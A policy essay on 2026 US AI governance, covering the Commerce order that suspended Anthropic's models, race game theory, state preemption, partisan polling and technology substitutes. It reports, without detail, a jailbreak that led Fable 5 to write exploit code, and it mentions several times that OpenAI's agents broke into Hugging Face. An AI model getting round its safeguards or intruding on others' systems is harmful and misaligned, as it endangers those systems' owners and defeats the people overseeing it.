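On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

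Three days later, at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

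### The legal power

Changes to export controls usually go through a public process in which companies can comment on a proposed rule. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau bypassed this process with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

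Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

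The second ground fits the order badly, because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, one company that sued over the order, had employees in Canada.

It is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. People who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions in which the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as such a release.

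The government's best response is probably that access may give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein also suggests that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled information, for example if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

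Members of Congress seem to have doubted the power too. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 law, what evidence he had, and whether he would hold other developers to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of the export-control bureau told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

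### The stated reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the letter. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Sacks also said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

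Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later tried the exploit on other models. All of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. Cutting China off from Fable 5 would therefore have denied it nothing that the Amazon report had revealed.

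Anthropic was judging its own product, but others could easily check its claim, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. The officials' fear also had some basis. Researchers had found a bypass within days of the release, the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. But this evidence was thin by the standard that opponents of SB 1047 had demanded in 2024, because nobody had observed any harm and the government published no tests of its own. The demand for proof rarely came up once officials described the danger as foreign.

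The obvious rival explanation for the June order is that officials held a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But that same month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company. The quarrel may explain why the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution but made only a request to OpenAI.

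### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

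According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government tests, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks.

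Apart from the classifier, these are the sort of duties found in a process rule, and Anthropic was already carrying out some of them. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane point out that he named no criteria for restoring them and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the promises bound only Anthropic.

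Anthropic had not objected to the government having such a power. Earlier in June, Amodei had argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. His company complained that the order had come without a fair and open process set out in law. It would therefore be wrong to count the episode as ordinary industry resistance to regulation.

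### The August framework

Trump's order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to decide how the voluntary review would work. They presented the result on 4 August at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would see the details. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that a document doesn't have to go to everyone just because it is unclassified.

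Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Companies submit a nearly finished model to officials from several agencies, who review it for up to 30 days.

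The framework appears not to cover models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer those models anyway. Some American companies with open models fear that customers will prefer products that seem to have government approval.

Companies would reportedly hold a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it, which goes further than most proposed AI laws. Laboratories often use new models internally long before release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running partly on an unreleased one. But companies submit a model only when it is almost ready to launch, so months of internal use could come before the review.

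People with opposing views on regulation complained about the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook only the companies have read can't protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work publicly.

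The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also described it as de facto licensing. Companies can decline a review, but they have all seen Anthropic lose its models for 18 days even though it had reportedly been through government testing. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework has delayed or changed any model.

### Why the same framing produced both results

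Officials who think of AI as a contest judge each proposal by whether it would leave America further ahead. That test favors an export order, whose purpose is to keep an American advantage from a rival, and counts against a general safety rule, which slows every American developer and no Chinese one. The Commerce Department could therefore rescind one export rule in 2025 for stifling innovation and issue a much harsher order a year later without abandoning the goal of dominance.

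Anthropic received the order three days after it released the models. California took a year after the veto of SB 1047 to enact another law, which doesn't prevent anyone from releasing a model. Congress also responded fairly quickly to another danger from abroad, setting a national speed limit nearly three months after the 1973 oil embargo began.

The order came quickly, but it took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes how the loss also weakened allies' cyber defences. As written, the order barred some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

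The order also dealt only with dangers that involve a foreign user. OpenAI's agents were not acting for a foreign spy when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and licensing foreign customers would not have prevented the break-in. Although this was a real intrusion and the Amazon report described a demonstration, the president's public response to the break-in and the summer's other accidents was the voluntary September accord, which has no penalties.

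The explanation from climate history carries over to the May draft, though the draft was never going to bind anyone. It doesn't carry over to the export order, where national-security framing sped up a binding measure. A narrower explanation fits AI better, namely that this framing delays general restraints on a country's own developers but speeds up measures that officials can present as keeping something from a rival.

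### A race between two countries

A simple calculation shows when a government would be right to fear holding back. In it, two rival countries each choose whether to race ahead with a technology or pause. A country that races alone gains an advantage *s*, and its rival loses the same amount. Each country that races also causes an expected harm *h* to both countries. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each suffers an expected harm of 2*h*.

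| Outcome for one country | Payoff | s = 3, h = 2 | s = 3, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | s − h | 1 | −1 |
| It pauses alone | −s − h | −5 | −7 |
| Both race | −2h | −4 | −8 |

A country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, if its advantage (s) exceeds the harm (h). If the rival pauses, racing is better when s − h > 0. If the rival races, racing is better when −2h > −s − h, which also reduces to s > h.

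With s = 3 and h = 2, both countries race and end up at −4, although both could have had 0. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same prisoner's dilemma. With h = 4, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs a treaty to stop. The greater danger leads to a better result, as long as both governments recognise it. The countries are trapped when the harm is serious but smaller than the advantage, because each ignores the harm it does to the other.

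In climate policy, *s* is the advantage a country gains over its rivals by burning cheap fossil fuel while they hold back, such as lower costs for its factories, and *h* is the damage that country's emissions do to each country. Because one country's emissions are only part of the problem, *h* was usually small compared with *s*. This is consistent with the US Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 against a treaty without targets for developing countries.

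In AI, *s* is the military, intelligence and commercial advantage of having the best systems. *h* is the probability that one country's systems cause a disaster, for example through the kind of botnet Amodei described, multiplied by the damage it would do to each country. Trump's comments on the slowdown in September imply a very large *s* and an *h* close to zero. Someone who accepts both values should want to race. The export order was an attempt to protect *s*, whereas a ban on unsafe releases would mainly reduce *h*.

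Cheap clean energy changes the climate game by shrinking *s*. Once solar power costs no more than coal, a country that keeps burning coal gains little over one that stops. If *s* falls from 3 to 1 while *h* stays at 2 and beliefs about warming don't change, racing alone yields −1 and pausing becomes the better choice.

AI has no equivalent of cheap solar power yet. A safe system as capable and cheap as a dangerous one would reduce what a country gains by taking risks, but it would not remove the whole advantage. Unlike solar panels, cyberweapons are worth less to a country once its rivals have them too.

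In the calculation, racing and pausing are all-or-nothing choices, which exaggerates the case against modest rules. Having to report safety tests barely slows a developer, so even a government determined to race could accept it. A 90-day wait is a bigger handicap, especially with Chinese models close behind, and Trump's worry about the May draft was at least about a real problem. The repeal of Biden's reporting duty is much harder to defend on these grounds.

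### Verification and disagreement about the harm

Suppose both countries agree to pause, with s = 3 and h = 2. A country that cheats without being caught gets 1 instead of 0. If its rival notices in time and starts racing too, the cheat gets −4. With a probability *p* of detection, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p,

which is less than 0 when *p* is above 20 percent. Inspection can therefore be quite unreliable and still make honesty pay. The general threshold is (s − h)/(s + h). If the advantage were 10 instead of 3, the threshold would be 67 percent, so the more a country expects to gain from winning, the better the inspectors have to be.

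These figures are based on the assumption that the rival notices the cheating before the cheat has gained anything. Governments can estimate emissions from fuel sales and satellite measurements, and a year of undetected coal burning gives nobody a decisive lead. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, an inspector who discovered the violation after six months would be too late to prevent that lead.

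Verification doesn't help if the governments disagree about *h* itself. Suppose one believes *h* is 4 and the other believes it is 2, with *s* still at 3. The cautious government pauses because it expects −7 from pausing and −8 from racing. The bolder one races and expects to gain 1. If the cautious government is right about the harm, the bolder one gets −1 and would have done better for itself by pausing.

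The bolder government also has no reason to sign a treaty, since it expects its rival to pause anyway. It values a joint pause at 0 and a race on both sides at −4, so a threat to race might persuade it to negotiate. But a government can't make that threat believable if it has said publicly how dangerous it thinks racing is. Warning about the danger can therefore weaken a government's bargaining position, unless its evidence is good enough to push the other side's estimate above 3.

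## The fight over state AI laws and whether AI safety is becoming partisan

Since 2025 President Trump and several Republican leaders in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. They have sought preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so sweeping preemption would cancel California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and put nothing binding in their place. In July 2025 all but one senator voted against preemption. If AI had already become a party issue, as climate did, Republicans would have supported it and Democrats would have opposed it.

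### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no.

The Senate's version was milder because a budget bill has to concern money. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states could still have regulated AI, but those that did could not have used a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

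Governors of both parties still objected, and 17 Republican governors signed a joint letter against the clause. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by negotiating with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* describes their compromise, which would have lasted five years and spared some laws, including those protecting children or country musicians. Blackburn then gave up on the deal. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she proposed removing the clause, along with another Republican, Susan Collins, and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the clause.

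The vote count makes senators look more united than they were. Even Cruz, who had defended the moratorium for weeks, voted to remove it. Without Blackburn's support he was probably going to lose anyway, and few senators would want to go on record against child-protection laws when they expected to lose.

The vote is also poor evidence about AI safety in particular. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), the Republican rebels' arguments were about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentions robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and looks forward to a national framework. A senator could hold all of these views and still dismiss fears of losing control of AI.

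### Trump's order of December 2025

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but he can make it expensive to keep. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set several agencies to work:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
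- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers.
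- Trump's advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

The exception for child safety addressed one of the complaints that had helped defeat the moratorium. The order did not mention catastrophic risk, though a federal reporting standard could override SB 53's reporting requirements. Trump's example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to give false results to avoid disadvantaging protected groups.

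That example shifted the argument to a subject on which the parties already disagreed. A Republican voter may have no opinion about incident reports from AI laboratories, but will probably have one about the government forcing "ideological bias" on a chatbot. The administration was still using the example in July 2026, after Colorado had repealed its law. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal singled out the Colorado law that month.

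### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and in return for this preemption, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. The draft also called for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. This made it stricter on audits than California's SB 53, from which state lawmakers had removed an audit requirement.

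House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups joined them (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan was therefore at odds with much of her party over a bill that would have regulated AI companies more tightly than any state did.

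By September Senate negotiators were discussing a bigger concession. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a draft that would still have overridden state laws. But it would also have legally required AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. That is a substantive rule, much like the ban in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In 2025 supporters of preemption had offered the states only access to a fund in exchange. Little more than a year later, the proposed exchange included a federal power to stop a release, though neither draft had become law by the end of November.

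The best-documented court cases of 2026 were brought by a company, Elon Musk's xAI. In July it sued Minnesota over a law against AI tools that generate nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. It also failed to get an injunction against a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and that case is before a federal appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, and the Minnesota ruling depended on timing, so these cases are weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

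### How climate became a party issue

Around 1990, Republicans and Democrats were fairly close on the environment. George H. W. Bush had promised action on global warming, and 89 senators voted in 1990 for a law that cut the pollution that causes acid rain.

In its best-known vote on climate, in July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution proposed by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that would limit industrial countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. It had no legal force, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol for approval. As with the AI moratorium, senators who disagreed with each other voted the same way. John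 Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for the resolution too.

Voters were not divided by party then either. In 1997 slightly under half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two in five Republicans. The House passed a cap on emissions in 2009 by 219 to 212, and even then eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. The Senate never voted on that bill.

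The parties therefore divided over climate only after eighteen years of delay following the Charney report. The 1997 vote shows that a legislature can block a climate treaty without party conflict, although the later partisan split prolonged the delay.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined years of American news coverage to study how the partisan split over climate change began. They found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican sceptics did, and that Republican voters became more sceptical after hearing from Democrats. If they are right, a party can turn the other party's voters against a cause by becoming its best-known supporter.

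### What voters think about AI

The longest series of polls by party comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

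The parties may have agreed in 2025 only because their views were moving in opposite directions and happened to meet that year. Between 2023 and 2025, the Republican figure fell from 59 to 50 percent and the Democratic figure rose from 46 to 51 percent. Two more years at the same pace would bring them to 41 and 56 percent, a gap of 15 points.

Pew's later survey, in February 2026, found larger changes in trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Most of that probably reflects the change of president. Republicans who distrusted Biden's government to regulate AI had less reason to distrust Trump's, whatever they thought of the technology.

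Trust in companies is a better test, because the companies did not change hands in 2025. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly, with a gap of one point between them. By 2026 the figure was 65 percent for Democrats and 53 percent for Republicans. An Axios Harris poll found a similar split. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and that Democrats now have almost no favourable opinion of them. It also reports a much smaller difference in attitudes to the technology itself, with 35 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans having become more positive about AI over the past year.

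Several 2026 polls also asked about the speed of AI development and its regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. An Annenberg survey, covered in The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, so Republicans may distrust it, but its figure for Republicans is in line with the others.

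| Question | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | February 2026, 5,119 adults | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | Labow |
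| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 2026, margin of error 3.5 points | 77% | 53% | The Brighter Side |
| Want more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in every row from 2026, but at least half of Republicans share the worry in every row. Overall support for more regulation in the Navigator poll rose six points in ten months, to 66 percent. A partisan gap of 22 or 24 points is large for an issue that few politicians discussed three years earlier. It is still well below the 2008 gap on global warming, which was about 35 points, with the two parties on opposite sides of 50 percent.

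The disagreement is mostly about what to give up for safety, whereas on climate many Republican voters came to doubt the danger itself. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about eight in ten adults overall called this extremely or very important. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A Politico poll in September had a similar result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries.

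Neither party has yet won a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Fifty-four percent of Republicans still said that AI was moving too fast two weeks after Trump called the scare a hoax, although his supporters could easily have followed him in opposing a slowdown.

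### Experiments on party cues

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether people take their opinion of AI from their party or chose the party because of other opinions they hold. The clearest experiments are about subjects other than AI. In a study the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When told which party supported the policy, students mostly sided with their own party, even if they would otherwise have disliked the policy, and they denied that the label had influenced them.

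Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found in 2014 that the proposed remedy can have a similar effect. In their study, 22 percent of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming when the text they read proposed government regulation as the answer, compared with 55 percent when it proposed free-market technology.

Opinions about AI should be at least as open to this kind of influence, because most people have had less time to form them. Researchers could describe the Obernolte–Trahan draft to a random sample, telling some people that Republicans wrote it, others that Democrats did, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. If support hardly differed between the groups, voters would not yet be following their parties. Researchers should also ask how dangerous people think AI is, because voters eventually changed their minds about the danger of climate change as well as the legislation.

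The Annenberg survey offers weak evidence that AI did not yet have a strong party label. Respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, according to the Miami Herald (2026), 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans said she would have done about the same, and the parties were closer on this than on several other issues. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that either party could gain by persuading the public that it had the right approach. If one did, voters might begin to sort by party on the issue.

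### AI on a climate-sceptic website

The popular website *Watts Up With That?* has disputed mainstream climate science for many years. On 26 October 2026 it ran a guest post that blames a charitable movement for much of the fear of AI and calls it crazy to pay for a campaign for "global governance of AI development". The objection fits Campbell and Kay's result, because someone who already dislikes international climate agreements has a reason to doubt any danger that seems to call for another international agreement.

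This could be an early sign that scepticism about climate and about AI are becoming parts of a single political outlook, but one guest post is very weak evidence, and we don't know whether it changed any reader's mind. In December the same site ran another guest post, *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), which complains that governments lean "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". Its writer distrusts official statements on both subjects, and is more worried about AI as a result.

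People who accept climate science can still reject warnings of an AI apocalypse. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), six researchers dismiss claims that such an apocalypse is imminent and argue that recklessly building ever larger systems is the bigger threat.

### Republican critics and divided Democrats

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies are Republicans. Besides Blackburn, they include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who joined Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 on a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing before release. Steve Bannon wanted the White House's review of new models to be compulsory. These critics tend to distrust large technology companies and worry about children and jobs, so they have reasons for wanting rules that don't come from Democrats.

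Democrats disagree among themselves at least as much. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Trahan was willing to suspend state laws in exchange for audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after Lofgren and other Democrats urged him to, and Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act.

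Those two decisions are the strongest evidence that party conflict does not explain the delay so far. In California and New York, Democratic legislatures passed limits on dangerous releases, and Democratic governors stopped them. Republicans had too few votes in either state to affect the outcome.

Party sorting better explains the fate of the duty to report safety tests in Biden's 2023 order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so after taking office, as we would expect from party sorting. But he also objected that the order burdened American companies in a race with China, and a Democrat who held that view might have dropped it too. Party sorting therefore carries over to one federal process rule at most, and not to the state bills.

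### What the Democratic victory changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an alert the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients two weeks after the election, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. None of these is the danger Hinton or Amodei had warned about, so the result is a mandate for some kind of AI regulation, but only loosely a mandate for AI safety.

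Democrats now control the committees, so they can investigate without passing a new law. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how the Commerce Department approves chip exports, how the military uses AI, and how companies test models before releasing them. A preemption bill without strong federal rules now has little chance because Democratic leaders decide what comes to a vote.

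Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. On WilmerHale's count, 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Assuming no Democrat defects, that would take 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans, or somewhat fewer if Democrats win the undecided seats. The outcome would depend on Hawley and Blackburn's side of the Republican party.

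The victory could also make those Republicans harder to win over. Until now the best-known politicians on AI safety have come from both parties. From January, Democrats will chair the hearings, and many will use them to attack Trump. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Republican voters could become less worried about AI because Democrats are talking about it. A veto would make the division even clearer. Trump could prevent that by signing a bill, and he has some reason to, because his approval on AI has fallen. In September, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of it.

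### What would show sorting by the end of 2028

Several kinds of data could settle the matter within two years.

- Votes in Congress on bills about frontier AI. Sorting would mean that nearly all Democrats vote one way and nearly all Republicans the other, and that bills stop attracting sponsors from both parties. The 2009 climate vote, with 52 members crossing over, is a useful comparison.
- Polls that repeat a question about the danger itself, such as Pew's on concern or AP-NORC's on speed. Questions about trust in the government are less useful, since the answers will probably change again with the next president.
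- The gap among people who follow politics closely. Party messages reach them first, so if sorting is under way they should move apart before everyone else does.
- Laws in states that Republicans control. If those states keep regulating AI companies against the president's wishes, the party has no single position for its voters to adopt.
- The Republican presidential primaries of 2028. A candidate who attacks AI companies and does well would be strong evidence against sorting.

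Small changes in the polls will not mean much. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points for all 2,140 adults. If about 900 of them belonged to each party, the margins are about 4.5 points for one party, 6 for the gap between the parties, and 9 for a change in that gap from one poll to the next. The September gap of 22 points is real, but a rise to 28 next year could be chance. A rise to 35 could not be, and would bring the gap to where it was on global warming in 2008.

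## Safer kinds of AI and the problem of missing substitutes

Party conflict over climate policy came late, but affordable alternatives to fossil fuels were scarce from the start. A government with a substitute to offer can ask people to switch to it rather than go without.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals and solar power

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Spray cans could use other gases, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Substitutes for cooling were harder to find. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacements in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 the company said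 it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and it endorsed international limits.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and governments later tightened this to a near-total ban from 1996. The main replacement in refrigerators and cars cost several times as much as the gas it replaced, so it would not have won customers on price. The treaty created a market for it, and its availability made the treaty's limits tolerable. It was still an imperfect substitute because, although it does not deplete the ozone layer, it is a powerful greenhouse gas. In 2016 governments agreed to cut its use too.

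Coal and oil had no such replacement. Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research website, calculates that solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation. In 2009, the year the House passed its cap on emissions, electricity from a new solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour, more than three times as much as electricity from a new coal plant. By 2019 solar had fallen to $40, while coal was still at about $109.

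Government policy helped make solar panels cheap, which Steve Newman leaves out when he describes climate policy as having to wait until technology made it bearable. Panels became about 20 percent cheaper each time installed capacity doubled. At that rate, cutting the price to a tenth takes about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in capacity, and somebody has to buy all those panels while they are still expensive. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in panel costs since 1980.

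Governments that would not limit coal still subsidized solar power, and cheap solar power later made limits on coal easier to accept. DuPont's chemists resumed work on a substitute only when they expected regulation. Waiting for a substitute before regulating can therefore prevent one from being developed.

### What a substitute for frontier AI would have to do

People buy coal for energy, which other sources can supply without the carbon dioxide. In AI, the service and the danger are harder to separate. A customer who pays for an agent that can work alone for a day on a company's computers is paying for much the same ability that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.

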